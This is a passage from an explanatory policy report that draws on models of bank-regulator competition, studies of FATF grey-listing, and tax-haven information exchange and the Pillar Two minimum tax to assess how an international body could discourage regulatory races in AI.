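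A body can reduce the problem by making penalties automatic, so that no member has to choose to punish, or by penalising members that fail to act. Some proposals for AI make enforcement a condition of a country's own certification. These approaches work only if members still comply when they would rather keep using the product.

### What the banking models add

The game allows only two levels of strictness and treats both governments as identical. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) drops these assumptions for bank regulation. Each regulator cares about the stability and profits of its own banks. Tighter rules at home make foreign banks safer, because banks lend to each other, but put domestic banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Regulators ignore the benefit abroad and worry about the disadvantage at home, so they all set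 standards too low.

A union with a single regulator would take these effects into account and set higher standards, but it would be less flexible because one standard has to fit every member. Countries with similar banking systems lose little by joining, while those with different needs may lose more from an unsuitable standard than they gain from ending the race to lower standards. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), adds that the gains from a union rise with financial integration.

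Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also prove that every country will prefer a union only if the union's standard is higher than the one the strictest country would set alone. A compromise between members' existing standards would hurt the most lenient country in two ways. That country would have to tighten rules that already suited it, and its strict neighbour would relax, making the neighbour's banks both riskier and more competitive. If AI regulation works in a similar way, averaging members' existing rules is a poor way to design a common one.

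The model also suggests that a union that starts small is unlikely to grow. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges*, explains that members of a partial union put their banks at a disadvantage against those outside it, while outsiders benefit from the members' tighter standards without joining. The spread of the Basel accord seems to contradict this, but the model contains no rating agencies or anyone else who rewards firms for meeting the standard. An AI body that started with a few members would be more likely to grow if customers, insurers or lenders treated compliance as evidence of quality.

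Harmonising one rule can lead regulators to loosen another. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, studies countries that share a minimum capital requirement but differ in how readily their central banks let troubled banks stay open. Banks in the more forgiving countries gain a competitive advantage. Central banks that care about domestic bank owners then have a reason to become more forgiving, and the outcome may move towards the worst policy in the group. Higher capital requirements in the forgiving countries could offset this, but a uniform standard rules them out. A common duty to test AI models might have the same weakness if each country still decided what to do about a failed test.

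The probability of detection may also depend on the body's own powers. Dell'Ariccia describes a 2015 model by Carletti and colleagues in which a central supervisor makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors to inspect the banks. A local supervisor may want to stop only the riskiest banks, while the centre would also act against moderately risky ones. A thorough inspection could then lead the centre to intervene against the local supervisor's wishes. If the disagreement is serious enough, the local supervisor will prefer not to know how risky the banks are, and the centre may learn less than independent supervisors would have. If the disagreement is milder, local supervisors keep inspecting and the tougher centre makes banks more careful.

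This is a serious problem for an AI body that relies on national regulators for its information. In the worked game, raising the penalty s from 5 to 10 halves the detection rate needed, from 0.6 to 0.3. But if national regulators respond to the heavier penalty by looking less carefully, the actual rate may fall by more than half. It would help if the body had its own staff to inspect companies directly, though governments would give up more control.

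### The case for competition

All of these models assume that stricter rules are better up to some point, and that governments know roughly where that point is. Suppose the governments in the worked game are wrong about the test, and mutual strictness is worth 6 instead of 10. Mutual leniency, worth 7, would then be better. An expected penalty above 7 would still force both governments to be strict, leaving each 1 worse off than under mutual leniency. Neither could discover the mistake by trying leniency, because the coordination body would penalize it for doing so.

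The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that the Basel accord's crude risk categories made the financial system less stable by encouraging banks to take more risk without holding correspondingly more capital. More than 100 countries had adopted the same categories. Genschel and Plümper count the accord as a success because it stopped countries from undercutting each other. Both may be right, since a coordination body can prevent undercutting and still spread a flawed rule.

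Experimentation is especially valuable where nobody knows which rules work, as is largely the case for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists less regulatory experimentation among the costs of international coordination, along with slow negotiations and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions. It also warns that without coordination, countries find it harder to deal with regulatory arbitrage and harm from abroad. However, competition does not guarantee useful experiments. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that AI companies may delay product launches to learn from a rival's experience. Governments may likewise wait for others to test a new rule.

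Preferences also differ, and a uniform rule would remove the choice that Tiebout's towns gave their residents. Lancieri and colleagues describe a "benign fragmentation" of AI rules, which works well when complying with several regimes is cheap and companies gain little from operating at scale. The second condition fits frontier developers poorly because they spend so much on each model. The argument for different rules is stronger for decisions that mostly affect the country making them, such as whether a school may use an AI tutor.

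Critics of coordination also worry that a common body could become a cartel of governments. *Regulatory Competition*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that rules can outgrow their original purpose and that competing regulators give businesses cheaper and more efficient alternatives. If governments agree not to compete, firms cannot escape a rule that serves officials or protects established companies. The payoffs in the worked game are the governments' own, so the payoff of 10 for mutual strictness may include benefits that citizens would not want. A race to the bottom harms the public only if governments would otherwise have chosen rules that serve the public.

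These arguments are weakest when harm crosses borders, because the victims did not choose the country that waived the test. A sensible response is to limit a common body to dangers that spread, such as stolen models or tools for making weapons, and to set a minimum that members may exceed. A bad minimum would still be hard to remove, so the body would need a regular procedure for revising it.

### Models of AI regulation

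Several researchers have modelled AI regulation with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful players instead of calculating the best move. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust AI, developers who decide whether to build it safely, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Developers have a reason to comply when the punishment, multiplied by the share of users who trust AI and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. This resembles the condition ps > 3.

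The regulators are the weak point. In the basic model, the difference between their payoff from enforcing and from not enforcing is

−c − x(1 − y)v,

where c is the cost of enforcement, x the share of users who trust AI, y the share of developers who build safely, and v the extra cost of punishing a developer. This is always negative, so regulators never gain by enforcing, however harsh the punishment for developers.

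Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. If governments pay regulators a reward b for each unsafe developer they catch, the expression becomes −c + x(1 − y)(b − v). This can be positive, but as more developers behave safely, 1 − y shrinks and the expected reward falls until it no longer covers the cost of enforcement. The second remedy is to publish regulators' records so that users can refuse to trust AI overseen by a lax one. Regulators then lose their funding if they neglect enforcement, and safe development can last as long as enforcement is not too expensive. Public listing by a coordination body could have a similar effect if users take it into account.

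*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) comes closer to modelling regulatory competition. In its model, a government licenses private regulators, which compete to oversee AI companies. Companies see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to act safely. Paying regulators only for catching violations fails because a good regulator deters violations and then earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The government must be able to discover those misses, so it still needs its own expertise. A coordination body could apply this idea by judging national regulators on the cases they missed instead of how many fines they issued.

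However, these models do not include rival governments. In the model by Bova and colleagues, one government sets the incentives for every regulator, and companies cannot move to another country to escape them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play the game, leaves competition between regulatory agencies to future work. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would achieve.

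The review also suggests that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If harm at home cut the payoff for being the only lenient government from 13 to 9, a government that expected its neighbour to be strict would choose to be strict too. Mutual leniency would remain stable, so the governments would still need to reassure each other, but they would not need penalties. If most of the harm falls abroad, each government would still be tempted to be lenient while its neighbour is strict.

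Some models from 2026 treat races in more detail, but the players are usually companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leader moves beyond a safety threshold. Evenly matched firms both pause unless they are too far past the threshold, in which case they race. Each further step adds no more risk than the one before, so pausing avoids less risk for firms that have already gone far. If governments face similar incentives, a coordination body would have an easier task if it were set up early.

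*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats countries as players and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Choosing a moratorium is different from choosing how strictly to regulate a company that might invest elsewhere. Lancieri covers more of the problem, including companies that share their gains from arbitrage with a jurisdiction in return for light regulation. However, the analysis is informal and does not specify the minimum penalty or speed of detection that a coordination body would need.

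## Statistical studies of the Financial Action Task Force's public lists

The models in the previous section do not show how large the penalty for leniency is in practice. Economists have tried to measure it for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publicly lists countries with weak controls on terrorist financing and money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income). Dozens of countries have entered and left the lists on known dates, so researchers can compare each country before and after those dates. They disagree about how much money a listed country loses. The evidence is stronger that listed countries pass the laws FATF wants, but there is little evidence that money laundering falls as a result.

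### How FATF lists a country

FATF was partly a response to regulatory competition. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on FATF, explained that the United States criminalised money laundering in the 1980s and soon realised that its banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries did not do the same. In 1989 it founded FATF with the rest of the G7 and several other countries, most of them European.

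FATF now has about 40 members, which agree on standards that have no legal force. Under these standards, countries should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, and make banks identify their customers and scrutinise the riskier ones. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the standards, although few of those countries had any say in writing them.

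Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describe how FATF evaluates a country. The whole process runs roughly as follows:

1. A team of about five experts studies the country's laws and visits for around ten working days. Its report rates the laws and, separately, how well they work in practice.
2. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the plenary (the meeting of FATF's members) discusses the report and settles its wording.
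3. A country with too many failing ratings enters an observation period, usually a year, in which it can show progress.
4. If it makes too little progress, it commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds it to the grey list. FATF updates its lists every February, June and October.
5. Once the country has substantially completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are being carried out and can be maintained. The plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

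FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire on October 25, 2024, with an action plan that covered financial supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and approved a visit, and on October 30 it removed the country from the list, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

FATF puts countries on its blacklist if they have serious weaknesses and do too little about them. It then asks other countries to apply extra checks to transactions with the listed countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. In late 2026 the blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF was asking for countermeasures against only the first two.

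This process is slow. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, so a government that relaxed its enforcement just after a visit might not get another for about that long. In the repeated game in the previous section, punishment delayed by six years deters a government only if its δ is at least about 0.89. FATF does follow up between evaluations, but mostly on weaknesses it already knows about.

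### How banks impose the cost

Grey-listing does not restrict any transaction. FATF does not ask banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains to American banks. Any financial cost arises because banks and investors choose to be more careful.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this process market enforcement. Banks have to check risky customers more closely because their regulators fine them if they don't. In the UCLA talk, Morse put fines for anti-money-laundering failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. There is no agreed way to measure a country's money-laundering risk, but FATF's list is a clear indicator that banks can easily put into their risk models.

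After FATF lists a country, payments to and from it may take longer and cost more. Many banks use software that updates its country ratings when FATF publishes a new list, then sends some payments to staff to check manually. Some foreign banks stop serving the country's banks because the business is no longer worth the trouble. Local banks, which would normally resist stricter rules, then have a reason to lobby for them.

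In the models, members may refuse to punish a lenient government because doing so hurts them too. FATF's grey list avoids this problem because no member has to impose a sanction. Banks act on the list out of self-interest, and most of them probably lose little by avoiding a small market.

The drawback is that FATF cannot control how strongly banks react. Morse said that some Caribbean countries once had four or five international banks and now have only one, partly because of the cost of anti-money-laundering checks, though new capital rules also contributed. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Nauru or Vanuatu. FATF has since told banks to weigh the risks of individual customers instead of abandoning whole countries, but it cannot order them to return.

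### How much money listed countries lose

Lagarda and Verastegui provide the most detailed recent estimates. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which FATF grey-listed at some point between 2000 and 2024. They measure bank payments, investment and currency transactions each quarter as a share of the country's GDP for that quarter. One of their methods estimates the equation

flow = α + θ + δz + controls + error,

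where α is the country's usual level, θ captures whatever affected all countries in that quarter, and z equals 1 within a few quarters of the listing and 0 otherwise. The number they want is δ, the average change in the flow around a listing. (It has nothing to do with the δ in the repeated game.)

The choice of controls matters because countries often have several problems at once. Lagarda and Verastegui use an algorithm to select controls from a long list of economic variables. It picks those that predict the financial flows, then those that predict a listing, and the final regression includes both sets. This makes it harder for researchers to choose, even unconsciously, the controls that give the most striking result. In the fullest versions, the estimated fall is 2.1–2.3% of quarterly GDP for bank inflows and 2.3–2.6% for capital inflows. A more flexible machine-learning method gives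 estimates of 1.8% and 2.3%.

In their other approach, they test for a sudden drop in inflows in the quarter when FATF publishes the list. They fit one line to the quarters just before the listing and another to those just after, then measure the gap between the two. Bank inflows drop by about 1.25 percentage points of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 1.43. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the drop in bank inflows is roughly $310 million. When Lagarda and Verastegui repeated the test as if the listings had happened at other FATF meetings, the gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that the meeting calendar did not cause it.

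Delisting reverses only 40–70% of the drop. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the incomplete recovery to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. A lasting loss makes governments more eager to stay off a coordination body's list, but it also reduces the reward for reform once a country is listed.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), reports a much larger effect. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, again using quarterly figures, and found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as loans each fell by roughly 3%. They also summarise earlier work by Kudrle; Farias and de Almeida; Collin, Cook and Soramaki; Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro; and Morse.

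| Study | Countries and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their shares of offshore banking |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 of them listed, 2000–2006 | Direct investment down by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | All countries on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
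| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | 126, of which 29 listed, 2000–2015 | No significant fall in bank inflows |
| Morse | 39, of which 10 listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down by about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Morse's 15–16% is a share of bank inflows and could be a small share of GDP, while Collin and colleagues counted payments regardless of size. But these differences in units do not explain why some studies found a clear drop and others found none.

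Annual data may hide short drops. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell sharply around the time of listing and recovered within a few quarters. Balakina and colleagues used annual growth rates, which would average the fall and recovery together. Collin and colleagues had monthly data and did find an effect.

Investors may also react before the listing, since an evaluation takes many months and its likely result can leak. Kida and Paetzold saw money leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate a drop in bank inflows of 1.55 points when they date the event from the first public announcement, and 1.25 points when they date it from the formal listing. A simple comparison of the quarters before and after listing would include some of the early decline in the baseline and so understate the effect.

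Selection is harder to deal with, because FATF chooses countries with weak institutions, which might have lost investment anyway. In Lagarda and Verastegui's simplest regression, which adjusts only for country and quarter, the effect on bank inflows is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It becomes significant after they add controls, especially American interest rates. They conclude that earlier researchers missed the effect because they lacked such controls, but the result also shows that the finding depends heavily on them. The importance of American interest rates is puzzling, because they are the same for every country in a given quarter, so a full adjustment for each quarter should already account for them.

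The studies' results may also differ because the lists changed. FATF first listed countries in 2000 but has run its present system only since 2010. Kudrle's data end before 2010, and Balakina and colleagues combine both periods. This can't fully explain the differences, though, since Kida and Paetzold's data also start in 2000 and they found the largest effect relative to GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that estimates are sensitive to which countries researchers include and how they define a listing. For example, Morse's result rests on the ten listed countries with complete economic data. If the sample includes all 47 countries listed in the period, the drop shrinks to less than 3% and is no longer statistically significant, although this wider comparison omits the economic controls.

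Grey-listing probably reduces capital inflows to countries that rely heavily on foreign banks, at least for a few quarters. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because estimates from the two studies that measure inflows as a share of quarterly GDP differ by a factor of about three.

The economic loss that ministers expect may matter more than the actual loss. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes governments using the threat of economic harm to weaken opposition to new laws, and businesses using it to press governments to comply. In the models, too, a government responds to the penalty it expects. A coordination body could therefore deter leniency with a penalty that turns out to be small, but only until enough countries have experienced it and found it bearable.

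### Whether governments change their laws

Morse's evidence on legislation is more striking than the evidence on money. Fewer than 10 countries had a law against financing terrorism in 2001. According to Morse, about 20 had a strong one by 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. Most of the change came after FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010, so the attacks of September 11, 2001 cannot fully explain the timing.

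Countries that FATF listed also changed their laws faster than unlisted ones. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Morse estimates that 60 months into the period studied, almost every listed country had adopted a strong law, while an unlisted country had about a 25% probability of having done so. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

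Some of this difference would probably exist even if banks ignored the list. FATF tells listed countries exactly which laws to pass and keeps them on the list until they do. The two groups also differed from the start. FATF lists countries for an accumulation of failings, and a government with one weak law in an otherwise sound system may feel little urgency to fix it. Morse's best evidence for market enforcement is that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. This pattern would be less likely if countries were merely following FATF's instructions.

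In the Philippines, lending by foreign banks barely changed when the country first joined the grey list, but it fell sharply later, especially after FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Sending money home from abroad also became more expensive, and the remittance industry, on which part of the country's growth depends, became an important advocate for new legislation. Morse presents this as a case of market enforcement, although a single country's lending figures cannot rule out other causes.

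Listing alone did not get Turkey to act. Turkey is a FATF member, and it changed its law so slowly that FATF threatened to suspend its membership. Morse considers this threat part of the reason Turkey finally acted. By 2022 Turkey was on the grey list again, along with Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, according to a Lawfare review of Morse's book.

These histories concern pressure on countries that already had weak rules. A coordination body meant to discourage regulatory competition also has to stop governments from relaxing their rules in the first place, which the studies of listing do not measure. Many listed countries were probably not using lax rules to attract business. They lacked trained investigators or had more pressing problems than money laundering. Financial centres such as Panama, Monaco and the Cayman Islands are exceptions, because they have more to gain from being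 easy places to keep money. Averaging them with Yemen and South Sudan gives a poor estimate of how a government behaves when leniency is profitable.

### From laws to enforcement to less crime

Anti-money-laundering laws are easier to pass than to enforce. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's demand that they criminalise money laundering. Banks still often fail to screen their customers. A leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers, a leak of files from a law firm, exposed banks and law firms that routinely broke anti-money-laundering laws. In field experiments that Nershi cites, banks in wealthy countries were among the worst at screening potential customers.

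FATF knows about this gap, and its evaluations have long rated effectiveness as well as laws. The new round puts more weight on results. But governments and evaluators disagree about what counts as effective enforcement, so rating it takes more judgement than checking whether a statute exists. Effectiveness ratings are often very low. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes it had assessed in the world's least developed countries rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

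A country can respond to listing by passing laws and creating agencies that do little. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear real economic costs. Panama and Turkey both returned to the grey list after leaving it. Their returns could reflect superficial compliance, but they could also have happened because standards rose and FATF caught problems it had missed.

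Listing gives a government a reason to produce whatever evaluators can count. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, increased its investigations and prosecutions before leaving the grey list. Investigations and prosecutions are much better evidence of enforcement than a new statute, but a government that wants to get off the list can bring easy cases against minor offenders and leave well-connected ones alone. On the final visit, the team also examines whether the reforms can be maintained, but the country is still on the list at that point, so the team has to predict what the government will do once the pressure has gone.

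Even genuine enforcement may not reduce money laundering, and nobody can measure the total amount laundered well enough to tell. Terrorism is somewhat easier to measure because researchers can count attacks. Morse said that countries have fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting comprehensive laws against terrorist financing, but cautioned that this is only a correlation. A government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other precautions too.

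The fall in financial flows doesn't settle the question either. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results measure pressure on formal finance, not reductions in crime. When foreign banks pull back, some customers may turn to informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency, which regulators find harder to monitor. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of this in the unexplained items in countries' balance-of-payments accounts. They found a slight increase at the time of listing, far too small to account for the whole drop in inflows. Most of the decline therefore seems genuine, but the money that did shift to other channels may well have included the funds most closely tied to crime.

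### Which countries the lists can reach

Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing affects emerging and developing economies about twice as much as advanced ones. In emerging and developing economies, bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.5%, compared with 0.9% and 1.2% in advanced economies. The effect was also somewhat larger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

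Poorer countries also make up most of the list. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) named 22 grey-listed jurisdictions in February. In June FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). Four more came off the list in October, leaving 18. None of the 18 is a member of FATF.

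FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey, Greece and South Africa. It removed South Africa from the grey list in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). But neither the United States nor China has ever been on the grey list, although Morse pointed out that American trust and real estate laws help people hide money. Even a small share of criminal money in the world's largest financial system could exceed everything laundered through a small country with very weak laws.

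FATF has tried to correct this. Under rules announced in October 2024, it prioritizes reviewing countries with too many failing ratings if they are FATF members, are high-income countries with more than two banks, or have financial sector assets above $10 billion (FATF, 2024). Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, told AML Intelligence that members meeting the criteria would enter the process automatically and could get a shorter observation period than countries with fewer resources.

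It is too early to know whether this will put more powerful countries on the list. FATF adopted the first two reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, only in October 2025. It adopted its evaluation of the United States a year later and planned to publish it in December 2026. A critical report would show that FATF can assess its most powerful member honestly, but listing that member would be a much larger step.

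Russia's case suggests how hard it is to list a country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and confirmed in February 2026 that the suspension still stood. Yet Russia is on neither the grey list nor the blacklist. The suspension keeps it out of FATF's meetings but does not give banks the signal that a listing would. FATF decides by consensus, so a few objecting members can prevent a listing.

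Governments punished Russia's banks far more severely outside FATF by having several cut off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. Morse described this as a bigger penalty than ordinary sanctions, but it did not end the war. Russia is an extreme case, since few governments would care as much about keeping bank supervision loose as Russia did about the war. It still shows that a large state may accept heavy financial losses when it believes its security is at stake.

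The United States and China would matter most to a coordination body for AI. Studies of FATF's lists can't be used to predict how either country would respond to being listed, because neither ever has been. Foreign banks lose little business by leaving Nauru, but few could stop doing business in New York. The dollar system is also one of the main reasons banks elsewhere take FATF seriously, so in listing the United States, FATF would be acting against the country that gives its lists much of their force.

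A public list could have more influence on smaller countries that want to host data centres and need foreign chips, loans and customers. A government in Argentina's position might reconsider an offer of light regulation if lenders charged listed countries more. Bodies modelled on FATF would need companies that have their own reasons to avoid listed countries, as banks do in finance. But if the list deterred only small countries from offering lighter rules, a developer could still find them in a large one.

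## Tax havens and the effect of exchanging information

A tax haven attracts foreign money by taxing it lightly and, often, by hiding who owns it. Since 2009, other governments have tried to reduce this advantage in three ways: treaties under which havens answer questions about named taxpayers, automatic yearly reports on foreigners' accounts, and a minimum tax that other countries can collect if a haven does not. The treaties mostly moved deposits to less cooperative havens. Automatic reporting has uncovered much more hidden wealth, even though the United States never joined the system. The minimum tax removes much of what large companies gain from low rates, but the United States pressured other countries into exempting US-based groups from important parts of it.

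### Exchange on request

Before the financial crisis, most havens refused to sign treaties requiring them to share bank information. In April 2009 the G20 threatened them with sanctions, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that develops tax standards, listed 42 havens as noncompliant. A haven needed at least 12 treaties to comply. Within five days every haven had promised to sign that many, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300.

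Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, point out that havens could easily meet the threshold while conceding little. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which does not help the countries losing tax revenue. A full network would have required about 11,000 treaties, and the pace of signing slowed considerably after 2010.

The treaties were also weak. A tax authority had to name a taxpayer and document its suspicion before the haven would answer. The United States made only 894 requests under its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

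To test whether the treaties affected savers anyway, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The data include, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They cover 13 havens, which hold about three-quarters of the deposits in all havens that report to the BIS. Johannesen and Zucman adjusted for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for changes that affected all pairs in the same quarter, much as Lagarda and Verastegui did for FATF's lists. They found that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11% relative to pairs without one. Some of these deposits belong to companies, which have no reason to react to the treaties. If tax evaders own about half of the deposits, theirs fell by roughly 22%.

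Most of this money seems to have gone to other havens. Deposits across all 18 reporting havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but they grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Data on pairs of countries show the same pattern. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. The increase was 1.8% in havens that also stayed out of an EU scheme for taxing savers' interest.

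Johannesen and Zucman tested other explanations for the fall. Havens had not chosen treaty partners whose deposits were already shrinking, and deposits that banks held with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change in response to treaties. The evidence on where the money went is somewhat weaker. When they controlled for everything that changed in each saver's country and each haven from year to year, the fall remained but they could no longer detect the shift to other havens. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks.

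Some savers might have left their money in place and started paying tax on it. Johannesen and Zucman tested this for one haven, using Swiss records of interest paid to EU residents. The share of interest that savers declared to their home countries rose over the period, but no faster among savers from countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland, and it remained at around 10–20%.

The treaties had some effect, since even a small chance of detection led some people to move their money. But havens that signed few treaties gained deposits from those that signed many, much as Elsayyad and Konrad's model of the last remaining haven predicts. The 12-treaty threshold made this worse by giving havens a reason to stop signing once they reached it. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favour a single agreement that covers all havens at once.

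### Automatic exchange

In 2014, governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, under which they exchange account information without needing prior suspicion. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts held by foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax authority every year. That authority passes the information to the account holders' home countries. The first governments began applying the standard in 2016. By 2022 it covered about €12.6 trillion of offshore wealth and 118 tax administrations, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of research by the EU Tax Observatory and others.

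Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimate that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5%. They compared havens with other countries between 2014 and 2017, assuming the standard gave savers no reason to leave countries that were not havens. They also found that the United States became an attractive place for deposits. The country has its own law requiring foreign banks to report on American account holders, but it never joined the standard.

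This fall is almost the same size as the one that followed the earlier treaties, so deposits alone do not show that automatic exchange works better. Deposits are a poor measure of success because a saver who starts paying tax can leave the money where it is. Parrinello reports that total offshore wealth did not decrease after the standard came in, but much less of it is hidden from tax authorities. Researchers using Danish tax records estimated that automatic exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Swiss compliance, by contrast, had not visibly changed in response to treaties.

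These results come from different countries and measure different things, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. It is also to be expected, because a tax authority that receives a list of accounts does not have to guess whose to ask about. However, Denmark may be an unusually favourable case, and Parrinello warns that countries with poorer data or less capacity to use it may not do as well. Wealth reported by havens is still about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold.

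Some of the missing wealth is in assets that the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property, which banks did not have to report. Governments have since agreed to exchange information on property and crypto-assets, but the first exchanges are not due until 2028. By January 2026, only 50 countries had committed to sharing information on property.

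Other people bought a new citizenship. Several countries sell it, in some cases for as little as $100,000, and a new passport can lead a bank to send its report to the wrong government. A study by Langenmayr and Zyska that Parrinello cites found that haven deposits from countries selling citizenship rose by about half after the sales began.

The most serious weakness of automatic exchange is that it relies on havens to make their banks report accurately. Alstadsæter and colleagues, also cited by Parrinello, found that the standard increased the return of money to savers' home countries by up to 73% where havens enforced it strongly, but had no effect where they enforced it weakly. A country can therefore join an information-sharing system, send its reports on time, and still attract tax evaders by not checking that those reports are complete.

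Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man show how this can happen. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, because the rules let it leave the reporting to smaller firms such as trust companies and investment funds. Clients controlled some of these firms and so were in effect reporting on themselves. Parrinello recommends making banks responsible for reporting every account they maintain, since a large bank has more of a reputation to lose.

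Havens that properly adopt the standard also risk losing business to the United States, the world's largest financial centre, which had still not joined by January 2026. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) compared the laws that 41 countries had used to adopt the standard. It called for more uniform laws and for international pressure on the United States to join.

### A minimum tax that others can collect

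Information exchange helps a country tax its own residents, but it does not stop another country from offering companies a low rate. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. The rules, known as Pillar Two, apply to a company's profits in each country separately. If a country taxes those profits at less than 15%, another country may collect the difference as a top-up tax.

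GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains which country collects the extra tax due under Pillar Two. The low-tax country may collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

Suppose a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The top-up is 10% of the profit, or €10 million.

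| Situation | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | €5m | €0 | €5m |
| The low-tax country charges a domestic top-up | €15m | €0 | €15m |
| The parent's country charges the top-up | €5m | €10m | €15m |
| Other countries charge it under the backstop | €5m | €10m | €15m |

The company saves €10 million by being taxed in the low-tax country instead of one that charges 15%, but the minimum tax removes that saving because the company pays €15 million whichever country collects it. The low-tax country's government then loses €10 million in revenue without benefiting the company, so it would do better to charge the top-up itself.

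The other countries do not need the low-tax country's agreement, and they need its cooperation only for the information used to calculate the tax. They also gain from acting, because the country that collects the top-up receives €10 million, whereas in the formal models punishing a lenient government left the punisher worse off. If enough countries have adopted the rules, a lenient government cannot expect the top-up to go uncollected.

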